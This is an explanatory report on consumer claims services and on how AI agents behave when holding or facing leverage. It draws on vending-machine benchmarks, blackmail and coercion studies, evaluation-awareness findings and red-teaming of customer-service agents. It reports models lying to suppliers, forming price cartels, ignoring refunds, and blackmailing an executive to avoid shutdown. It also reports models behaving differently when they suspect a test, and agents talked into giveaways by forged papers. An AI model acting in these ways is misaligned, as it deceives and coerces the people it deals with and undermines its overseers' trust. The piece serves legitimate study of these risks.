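The evidence on flight compensation is much better, because EU auditors have studied it. EU law entitles air passengers to €250, €400 or €600 for long delays and cancellations, depending on the flight distance, unless extraordinary circumstances caused them. Claim agencies pursue the money for passengers and keep a share. The European Court of Auditors' *EU passenger rights are comprehensive but passengers still need to fight* (2018) found fees of up to 50%.

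Slides by the consultancy Steer, published by the Council of the EU, show that the share of eligible air passengers who successfully claimed compensation rose from 8% in 2011 to 37.5% in 2018. Claims agencies probably account for part of that rise. Lexgo's *Regulation 261/2004 on air passenger rights* quotes a study in which most airlines said that 30% to 40% of their claims came through agencies. If agencies also brought about 35% of the successful claims in 2018, they won compensation for 13% of eligible passengers. The other 24% claimed successfully without an agency, which is three times the total share for 2011. Agencies therefore can't have handled all the additional claims, although their advertising may have taught some of the other passengers to claim.

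In their survey, the auditors asked passengers why they hadn't claimed. About 34% didn't know what they were entitled to or how to proceed, a problem an agent can fix by explaining the rules. But 42% thought they were unlikely to get a satisfactory response, and another 15% found the process too troublesome. These passengers needed someone to persist for them, or someone the airline would take seriously.

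One passenger in the auditors' report, whom they call Dolores, arrived in London more than six hours late. The airline ignored her claim, refused it after several reminders, and paid only after she hired an agency. Her entitlement was presumably the same throughout, but the airline now faced a firm that earns its money from such claims and might well sue.

Airlines also pay some claims because contesting them would cost more, as shops do in small card disputes. Many disputes go to a mediation body that is free for the passenger but charges the airline for each case, whatever the result. Some airlines told the auditors they would rather pay the compensation than the fee.

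In the worst abuse the auditors found, some agencies had claimed compensation without the passengers' knowledge. Greece responded by requiring the lead passenger's bank details with each claim, so that the money couldn't go straight to the agency. Claims through agencies fell by more than half. Some of the missing claims were probably bogus, but agencies may also have dropped legitimate ones because they could no longer be sure of collecting their fee.

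Even an honest agency isn't always worth hiring. With a 50% fee on a €400 claim, a passenger ends up €200 better off if the airline would have ignored them, but €200 worse off if it would have paid at the first request. A consumer agent that files the same claim for a few cents of computing could help in both cases. The auditors' idea of making airlines pay automatically was even cheaper.

### Payment protection insurance

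British banks spent years selling payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many buyers didn't need it or could never have claimed on it. Banks eventually paid back more than £38 billion in the largest redress exercise in British consumer finance.

Customers could complain for free to their bank, and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Claims-management companies complained on customers' behalf, found many of their clients through cold calls and text messages, and often kept a quarter of the payout or more. The UK's National Audit Office estimated in 2016 that these companies had taken between £3.8 billion and £5 billion in under five years. Parliament capped their fees at 20% plus tax in 2018.

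Claims companies reached people who would otherwise never have complained, but they had little reason to check claims first, because filing a hopeless one cost them little more than postage. Banks complained about claims from people who had never bought the insurance. The ombudsman charged many firms £550 per case regardless of the outcome, so a bank could save money by paying a small claim it thought was wrong.

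The ombudsman has since shifted part of that cost to claims companies. Since April 2025 it has charged them £250 a case after a free allowance, or £75 if the customer wins. A company that checks its claims therefore pays much less than one that doesn't. A similar fee could work for companies that run consumer agents, without charging people who complain for themselves.

### Mass arbitration

Many American companies' terms require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time, which rules out class actions. The company usually pays most of the arbitration fees. That cost little when few customers filed, but law firms learned to sign up thousands of customers online and file all their claims at once.

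About 31,000 customers filed claims against Uber over its food-delivery fees, and the American Arbitration Association billed the company roughly $91 million, or $2,900 a claim. Uber sued to avoid paying, but a New York appeals court turned it down in 2022, pointing out that Uber had chosen to rule out class actions.

Mass arbitration puts pressure on a company before anyone has looked at the merits of the claims. If a claim is worth $200 and answering it costs $2,900, the company has good reason to settle even if it expects to win nine cases out of ten. Defenders of the tactic argue that companies wrote the arbitration terms themselves and that most of the claims would otherwise never be heard. This is a good defense when the target is Uber, but it would be a poor one if the target were a grinder shop that had copied its terms from a website.

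Checking claims was also a problem. Samsung objected that a list of some 50,000 claimants included people who had died or weren't its customers, and in 2024 a federal appeals court overturned an order that would have required the company to pay the arbitration fees. The arbitration association now charges a flat fee to open a mass case, and lawyers must affirm that the details of each claim are correct.

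### Lower bills and denied insurance claims

Bill negotiation services such as Billshark and Rocket Money contact a customer's cable or phone company and ask for a discount that the company does not owe. Their leverage is the chance that the customer will leave. The services typically keep a large share of the first year's savings. Independent figures on how often they succeed are hard to find.

A threat to cancel is mild, since customers may leave whenever they like. It is a bluff if the customer doesn't intend to switch, and the negotiator usually has no reason to ask whether they do. Billshark relies on human negotiators, but software now makes these calls as well. Pine AI advertises an agent that phones companies about anything from airlines to medical bills. It charges only if the agent succeeds, which gives Pine AI a financial incentive to use whatever tactics work.

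Tools that appeal health insurance denials have a stronger case, because so few patients appeal. The health research group KFF found that people with HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the denials that were appealed. Patients with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate for everyone else would be lower. Even at half that rate, appealing the remaining denials would get insurers to pay for a great deal more care.

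Counterforce Health drafts letters appealing health insurance denials at no charge, and Claimable has charged about $40 each. Both use language models to combine the denial letter with the patient's history and medical research. Claimable has advertised a success rate above 80%, but that is its own figure and covers only the cases it chose to take. Citing an invented study could cause an appeal to fail, but the patient can read the letter first and has a strong incentive to do so.

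### Comparing the services

| Service | Did it check claims first? | Did its fee reward volume? | Did the customer see what it sent? | Who was the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay parking bot | Yes, with a few questions | No, it was free | Yes in New York, where users filed their own appeals; less clear in Britain | Local authorities |
| DoNotPay legal letters | Barely | No, but a subscriber could send more at no extra cost | Usually, as a download | Anyone |
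| Flight agencies | Varied | Yes, a share of payouts | Not always; some passengers didn't know of the claim | Airlines |
| Payment-protection claims firms | Often poorly | Yes, a share of payouts | Often only a form to sign | Banks |
| Mass arbitration | Varied | Yes, and the pressure also grew with the number of claims | Often only a sign-up page | Large companies |
| Bill negotiators | Little to check | Yes, a share of savings | Rarely | Cable and phone companies |
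| Insurance appeal tools | Partly, from the denial letter and records | No, free or a flat fee | Usually | Insurers |

The problems were concentrated in services that took a share of each payout, lost little on a bad claim, and didn't show customers what they were sending. DoNotPay was an exception on the last point, since most users could read its letters. But reading a demand letter doesn't help users much if they can't tell a good one from a bad one.

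An agency that earns a share of the payout will avoid weak cases if it has to take the airline to court at its own expense. But when targets pay without contesting claims, the agency has a reason to bring weak ones too, because they earn as much as strong ones.

### Threats or entitlements?

Most of the money came from entitlements that people hadn't claimed. Delayed passengers and borrowers who had been mis-sold financial products were already owed compensation, and many of the parking tickets should never have been issued. The services found these people and stated their claims in the right form.

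But stating a claim correctly often wasn't enough, and Dolores had stated hers several times. Airlines and banks paid partly because refusing meant a fee or a lawsuit. Both the agency and the airline knew this, so nobody had to write a threatening letter. The leverage was real and closely connected to the claim. Bill negotiation is the clearest case of success where the customer wasn't entitled to anything, and it yields discounts rather than compensation.

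This is encouraging for a consumer agent that looks up what its user is owed, asks for it and files the next form if the company refuses. It offers much less support for an agent that starts with threats. DoNotPay's demand letters are the closest precedent for such an agent, but nobody outside the company seems to have measured how often they worked.

Nearly all the targets were also large organizations with staff to answer complaints. Wrongly paying a £400 claim made little difference to a bank. There is no comparable evidence on how the same volume of claims from a service would affect shops run by one person.

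The bigger gap concerns agents that improvise. A lawyer can read a template once and know what thousands of people will receive, even if the template is bad, as DoNotPay's was. An agent instead writes a new message each time and adjusts it to the reply. According to Info-Tech Research Group, DoNotPay itself has evolved from simple legal templates into agents that negotiate with companies and sometimes with their chatbots.

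In December 2022 Browder demonstrated a bot built on a language model that got Comcast's customer service chat to take $120 a year off an engineer's internet bill. Browder acknowledged that the bot had exaggerated the engineer's outages. The parking bot could not have done that, because it could only send text its author had written. It also couldn't have searched a shop's records, noticed the missing sales tax and decided to bring it up.

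## How AI models behave when they hold leverage

When a seller refuses a request, an agent that writes its own messages has to drop the matter, ask again or apply pressure. Researchers can't see most of what consumer agents choose in real disputes because the messages are in private inboxes, so they have had AI models run simulated businesses and read the messages the models wrote to suppliers, customers and rivals.

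### A simulated year of selling drinks

The best-known of these tests is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI agents. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model can't pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

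Some of the simulated suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model receives instructions that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score. Each model is therefore a customer, a seller and a competitor at once, with some leverage in each role.

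### Threats over real and imagined losses

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the threats that most resemble those in a consumer dispute. After paying a supplier that then went bankrupt, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, threatened to complain to the FTC and California's attorney general and to go to small-claims court. Andon Labs called the threats perhaps reasonable.

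The model's threats were mostly legitimate by the tests that courts use. The model had paid, and all three threats were about that payment, so they were clearly connected to its claim. The threat to complain to the attorney general was the riskiest under California's extortion law, but after *Flickinger* a judge might accept even that.

The threats probably wouldn't have worked, though. A company that has closed has little left to lose, so *h* is close to zero. A good agent would also have looked up bankruptcy law before writing. If the company has filed for bankruptcy in the United States, the law automatically stops most creditors from suing it, and they have to file a claim in the bankruptcy case instead.

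Earlier models made threats over losses that hadn't happened. In the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, Backlund and Petersson describe a run in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money without delivering. Haiku threatened legal action in increasingly wild emails and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay. In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided it had closed its business. When the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

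Fable 5 at least had its facts right, but the recipient of such a threat may not be able to tell whether the agent's claims are true. A small supplier might pay Haiku just to stop the emails.

### Inventing a better offer

Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". This email was much milder than the one about small-claims court, but it was the dishonest one. The threat to leave was legitimate, since any customer may buy elsewhere. But the model lied about its fallback, and a wholesaler can't easily find out what a rival quoted in a private email.

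Models also misremember prices, so some false quotes may be honest mistakes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. All three models lied to suppliers by that standard:

- Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the results. It also turned three weeks of business with that distributor into months.
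- Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45.
- GPT-6 Sol invented a quote from its current supplier, the first time the company had seen a GPT model lie to suppliers.

In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. The competitor only had to beat $1.35, so the lie could have cost it up to $175 on 500 cans. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, got a 40% price cut by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier, according to the website Claude World. It had also ordered from that supplier's competitors.

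These suppliers were simulated, so we can't infer from their concessions how often a real wholesaler would believe such an email. The models' willingness to send it is the more useful finding. A consumer agent could use the same tactic on the grinder shop by writing that the bank has already agreed to reverse the payment.

### Truces, threats and dependence

In July 2026, the Arena brought together Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models knew that their rivals were also AI, but they wrote to one another under human names. They could also write to "management", which always sent the same noncommittal reply and never stepped in.

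*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account, describes how one price truce collapsed. The models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report it, because undercutting was competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol wrote to management and demanded a fine, disqualification or both.

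That complaint had a nexus, since it concerned the agreement at issue, but it was not made in good faith. Sol had broken the agreement first, and price-fixing between competitors is generally illegal. An agent that complains to an authority whenever doing so might help its score could waste a regulator's time with similar complaints.

Opus 5 broke more agreements than Sol did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) lists 11 broken truces for Opus across all runs, two for GPT and one for Kimi. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus also included threats in its business emails.

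Breaking promises makes later threats less effective, because a target pays only if it expects payment to prevent the harm. Let *r* be the chance that the threatener does the harm even after being paid. The earlier rule then becomes:

(*p* − *r*) × *h* > *c*

The grinder shop's owner would lose $300 from a review and would pay $69 more to avoid it. If the buyer is certain to post after a refusal, the owner should pay only when the chance of a review after the refund is below 77%. If the buyer would follow through only half the time, that limit falls to 27%. An agent's threats would soon stop working if it became known for taking refunds and posting anyway.

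Some models also tried to create leverage. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". TechFeed reported that Opus 5 offered bulk discounts to rivals who followed its prices. On Frankfurt's account, such a discount starts as an ordinary offer. It could become a threat once the rival has nowhere else to buy and the supplier makes an improper demand, such as that the rival follow its prices. Deliberately creating that dependence would also matter under Lord Burrows's test in *Times Travel*.

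Collusion varied a lot between models. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. That gap is suggestive, but two models equally prone to collude would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still lied to suppliers.

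### Refunds

When a customer asks a model for a refund, the model already has the money, so it can win the dispute by doing nothing.

Over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. TechRepublic reports that in one run Opus saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Opus had correctly noticed that the simulated customers had no leverage.

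Opus kept only about $108 more per game than Sol by not paying refunds, roughly 1.5% of Opus's final balance of about $7,000. Sol still won the July round with about $7,400, while Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200.

Several press accounts name a different winner. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 beat its two rivals with an average balance of $11,182. That figure, a record at the time, came from five solo runs of Vending-Bench 2, not from the Arena. The mistake makes broken truces and unpaid refunds look like the strategy that set the record, but Opus had no rivals to make truces with in the solo runs.

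Newer models haven't consistently treated customers better. Opus 5.5 refuses refunds, and Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw and kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for.

### Does dishonesty pay?

The solo results that Andon Labs published in September give no simple answer:

| Model | Average balance after a solo year | Lied to suppliers? |
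|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

Astra, the most profitable model, never lied, so a model doesn't need to deceive suppliers to do well. But Astra may have earned the most because it is better at finding suppliers and planning orders, and it might have earned even more by lying.

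A comparison of models from the same company suggests the opposite. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deceptive tactics in that model, unlike in its predecessors, but the model also earned less than they had. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so the cleanest test would run one model with and without an instruction never to misstate a fact, and compare the balances.

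### Tests of coercion and blackmail

The Manager Coercion Benchmark, published in July 2026, provokes models more directly than the vending tests, which leave them free to threaten or not. A model manages another AI agent that refuses to follow instructions, and the researchers record how far the manager escalates on a nine-step scale of pressure. According to TechRepublic, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation across the models tested.

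That is encouraging, because such an instruction is easy to add. But a buyer doesn't have the authority over a shop that a manager has over a subordinate. "Do not coerce" is also harder to apply to a dispute. A cautious agent might read it as forbidding the court message, which a cheated customer may need, while another might decide that a truthful tax report isn't coercive. "Mention only steps that concern this purchase" would be easier to follow.

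*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues, tested whether AI models would resort to blackmail. The study put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they could discover that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. With an added instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, the rate fell from 96% to 37%.

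Those models are old, and the researchers deliberately left them few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The models also had no underlying claim and were acting for themselves, not for a user. Still, the study is a reason not to rely on instructions alone, because the model used the affair in more than a third of runs even after a direct prohibition.

### Bargaining with and without threats

A user deciding whether to let an agent make threats would want to know how much better the settlements are and how many deals fall through. Experiments that isolate threats by AI negotiators are hard to find, but related work gives some clues.

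In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi and colleagues had language models bargain with one another. A model that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by 20% against GPT-4. The tactic involved no threat, though a human counterpart would have reason to resent the pretense.

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a much larger competition in 2025, in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, which suggests that an agent can be friendly without giving in easily. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share, but dominance includes much more than threats, so the study doesn't show that threatening works.

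An agent can look more effective than it is if its maker counts only the deals it closes. Suppose a mild agent settles 90% of disputes and gains its user $40 each time, while a tough one settles 60% and gains $55. The tough agent has the better average settlement, but it gains $33 per dispute, compared with $36 for the mild one. The tough agent's user also has more disputes left to take to a bank or a court.

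The classic experiment on threats used people. In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of players run imaginary trucking companies whose shortest routes shared a one-lane road. Slow deliveries cost money, so both did best by taking turns. In some pairs, one or both players also had a gate that could block the other's truck:

| Players with a gate | Pair's combined result, in imaginary money |
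|---|---|
| Neither | $2.03 gained |
| One | $4.06 lost |
| Both | $8.75 lost |

Even a player with the only gate lost $1.19, whereas players in the same role gained $1.22 when nobody had a gate. The players couldn't talk to each other, which probably made their results worse. Agents can talk, so they might settle before anyone closes a gate. But if a consumer's agent threatens a chargeback and the shop's agent threatens to close the customer's account, each has the equivalent of a gate. Researchers should test how often agents carry out such threats.

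### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly notice when they are in a simulation. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details from the benchmark's paper about how the simulation models demand, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It thought a supplier's closure was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

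Suspecting that it is in a simulation can make a model behave worse. Fable 5 thought it could skip a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". A model might be more honest with customers it believes are real than these runs suggest.

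In other tests, by contrast, models misbehaved less when they were told, or wrote, that they were being tested. In November, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a test that tempted models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%, though peralice calls these results tentative. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used the affair for blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

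We can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by assuming that its real behavior is always better, or always worse, than its test behavior. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audits found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice it made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behavior.

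Real businesses would give better evidence. Anthropic had already let Claude run a small office shop with Andon Labs, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* now has agents start companies of their own. In December, the companies listed on its page included a seller of same-day funeral programs that had made two sales and lost $503. These companies have had too few customers so far to show much about how agents handle disputes.

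The scoring also limits how far the results apply, because an agent judged only on its bank balance has no reason to value a supplier's trust beyond the end of the year. Real consumer agents have other instructions and some built-in restraint. But a user who says "get the whole $180 back" and then leaves for work has given an agent a goal almost as narrow, so the vending results are more relevant to consumer disputes than their odd setting suggests.

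Few of these tests measure whether a threat was justified. A count of threats would treat Fable 5's complaint about the bankrupt supplier the same as Haiku's one-second ultimatum, though only Fable 5 had lost money. A better test would give an agent the same dispute twice, once with a valid claim and once with evidence that the claim is wrong. Each time, it would then offer the agent an unrelated secret about the seller. A good agent would press the valid claim, drop the invalid one and ignore the secret in both cases.

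## How firms' AI agents respond to threats

A business that uses an AI agent to answer customers can lose by paying people it owes nothing or by rejecting valid claims. The best-documented case of an agent paying too readily comes from the small shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a shop. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the chat app Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who soon talked it into handing out discount codes, cutting prices it had already quoted and giving away items, including an expensive tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius praised the point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them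 again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of the blind spots of the shopkeeper, Claudius, because both ran on the same model. Requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more, and weeks with a loss became rare.

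The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a trial in the paper's newsroom, where outsiders put Claudius under more pressure. At first it refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine, until it made everything free for two hours. Another demanded that it stop charging, citing a company rule he had made up, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought the PlayStation and gave it away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

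A second version, with a newer model and the AI manager, held out longer. Then a journalist produced forged board papers that suspended the manager's authority. Claudius warned the manager that the papers looked fabricated, and the manager asked for confirmation but eventually accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic said that this model had fewer guardrails than its public ones, and that the long chat history may have crowded out its instructions.

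Neither account describes anyone getting free goods by making a threat. The invented rule comes closest, since breaking a company rule suggests trouble, but the journalist named no consequence. Whether an agent is deceived, flattered or threatened affects which defense will work. False authority and invented rules change what an agent believes, so checking with the real board would have exposed the forged papers. Flattery and persistence exploit an agent's eagerness to please, which stricter instructions or training can reduce. But a credible threat can work even on an agent that has its facts right and doesn't want to please anyone. The owner of the grinder shop would have a reason to pay an extra $69 to avoid a review that would cost the shop $300, even if the buyer were rude and the owner knew exactly what had happened.

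### Tests of customer-service agents

Researchers have measured how often these agents break their own firm's rules. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, gave an airline's agent a written policy and had a second model play a customer who wanted something the policy forbade. They tried 20 such requests four times each, with GPT-4o on both sides:

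| What the customer did | Forbidden requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Simply asked | 42.5% |
| Kept insisting | 47.5% |
| Appealed to emotion | 50% |
| Planned a false story around the policy | 70% |

Customers who insisted succeeded in only four more conversations out of 80 than those who simply asked, a difference that could easily be chance. Customers who lied succeeded in 22 more. Trying repeatedly also helped. When the customer just asked, 60% of the requests succeeded at least once in four tries. A consumer agent could start the same conversation four times in minutes, which few people would do.

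GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones still have the problem. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a retailer and customers who pursued a forbidden outcome, such as a refund to a new gift card without the required approval. When the agent refused, the customer tried another tactic, such as claiming urgency or demanding a manager. If the policy allowed some other solution, the customer finally asked for that. The agent failed if it broke the policy or didn't provide the permitted solution, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

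| Model | Failed under pressure | Failed after an unrelated, legitimate request | Failed under pressure with automatic rule checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 64% | 35% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 64% | 37% |

The average failure rate rose by 17 percentage points when the customer first asked for something ordinary and got it. Hashemi Rad and colleagues think the ordinary request builds trust. A commanding tone had a smaller effect that varied between models, raising Mistral's rate by about 7 points. Showing two of the models the full policy again before the forbidden request didn't help.

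The automatic checks, which block actions that break a written rule, cut failures by about 8 points on average. When another model reviewed each action, failures fell by about 9 points, but two models scored slightly lower on a measure that also counts legitimate requests.

These tests mix several kinds of pressure, so they don't show what a threat adds. *EIBench* (2026) includes a case much closer to the review message. A customer wants a full refund 35 days after a purchase, though the shop allows refunds only within 14 days, and threatens to leave bad reviews. One model repeated the policy in every reply, and the simulated customer ended up angrier. After training, the model acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was really wrong and, instead of a refund, offered a remedy that the policy allowed. The customer accepted it. This is one example and may not be typical.

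In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), seven models handled simulated complaints based on real ones, and they often offered compensation before they understood the problem. Spending more didn't make them better at handling complaints. Qwen3-32B, for example, offered 40% more goodwill money than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and did less well. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a procedure to follow, its quality score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5 and its goodwill spending fell slightly. This fits Anthropic's experience with Claudius.

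### When a firm must honor what its chatbot said

A firm might hope to disown a concession that its agent should not have made. Air Canada similarly tried to disown its chatbot's incorrect answer about bereavement fares. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told him that customers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

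In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". The member reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling was for *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. Without the false statement, Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. The grinder's buyer, however, had paid before any argument about a refund. If the shop's agent promised $180 and the owner withdrew the promise, the buyer would probably have to argue that the two sides had made a binding settlement, which *Moffatt* doesn't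 address. A buyer who used forged papers to get the promise could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it, and a firm might cite duress to undo a settlement made under an illegitimate threat.

Business Law Today notes that *Moffatt* isn't a court decision. Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* says the tribunal that decided it hears small claims of up to $5,000. Courts elsewhere could decide differently, but a firm that gives an agent authority over refunds should still expect to pay for many of the agent's mistakes.

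### Why giving in attracts more threats

Suppose a threat costs *k* to send, succeeds with probability *q*, and gets the sender *v* more than a polite request would. Sending it pays whenever:

*qv* > *k*

For a person, *k* includes the time, the awkwardness and any risk of losing the account. If these add up to $10 and a successful threat is worth $40, threatening is worthwhile only if it works more than a quarter of the time. If an agent can make the threat for five cents and its user feels no awkwardness, the threat only has to work more than once in 800 tries, so almost any firm that sometimes gives in would be worth threatening.

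When a firm's agent pays customers who make threats, other customers may bear the cost. Suppose a firm sets aside $20,000 a year for goodwill payments, and 1,000 customers have equally good complaints. If 100 of them make threats and get $40 each, that leaves $17.78 for each of the other 900. If 400 do, it leaves $6.67 for each of the other 600. The firm could instead increase the budget and raise its prices, which would spread the cost over all its customers. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, also warns that a few users can obtain concessions they aren't entitled to and shift the cost to others.

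There is slight evidence that pushier customers already do better. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) had four models handle 400 return requests that Amazon's policy left open to interpretation. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases, so a customer's manner could make a difference in many of them. Neurotic and extraverted customers got slightly better results, and agreeable ones slightly worse. However, the largest of these correlations was only 0.11, and being agreeable is not the same as making no threats.

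Each concession can still look sensible by itself. In the earlier chargeback example, refunding the sale costs the seller $40, while refusing and fighting the dispute costs $59. But always refusing is cheaper overall if it deters enough people from trying. If a seller who always pays would get 100 groundless threats a year, those refunds would cost $4,000. Always refusing would cost less if no more than 67 people still made the threat and carried it out, so it has to deter about a third of them. It can't deter anyone who doesn't know the seller's policy.

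### An agent that never yields

That calculation assumes the threats are groundless. An agent that refuses everyone also refuses customers who are owed money. Claude Opus 5 mostly did this in Vending-Bench Arena by ignoring refund requests.

Training an agent to be tougher could make this worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that AI buyers often gave in within the first few turns. They trained one with a reward based on how much money it saved, and it learned to start with low offers and hold out, even against hostile sellers. This is reasonable for haggling over a price, but an agent trained to pay out as little in refunds as possible would have no reason to pay a valid claim unless refusing it cost more.

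An agent can also shortchange a customer without refusing anything. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether a firm's agent pushes store credit and whether it mentions that the customer could get a refund to their card instead. A customer who accepts the credit may never learn about the refund, and so wouldn't complain to the firm.

An agent also shouldn't treat every threat as a sign of bad faith. Some cardholders have to try to settle with the seller before going to their bank, as the sender of the dispute notice does. An agent that ended the conversation when a customer mentioned their bank would penalize these customers for following the rules.

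### Four remedies and their weaknesses

The most principled response is to decide on the evidence and ignore the threat. The agent would look at the photograph of the chip, the delivery record and the policy, and reach the same decision whether or not the buyer mentioned a review. A firm could easily test this by giving its agent the same dispute with and without the threat and comparing the results.

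Evidence for a refund claim takes effort to provide, and a buyer can fake a photograph. In an example from *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent followed a "no evidence, no refund" rule and kept asking for photos from a customer who had refused to send any. The requests came across as stalling, and the customer's satisfaction score was 1 out of 5. A shop that ignores the threat of a bad review may decide the claim correctly and still get the review.

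A firm can also pay polite customers as much as it pays those who threaten. This makes *v* zero, so customers gain nothing by threatening, however easy it is. But paying all 1,000 customers in the goodwill example $40 would cost twice the budget. Paying everyone $20 would stay within the budget, but some customers who expected $40 might then carry out their threats.

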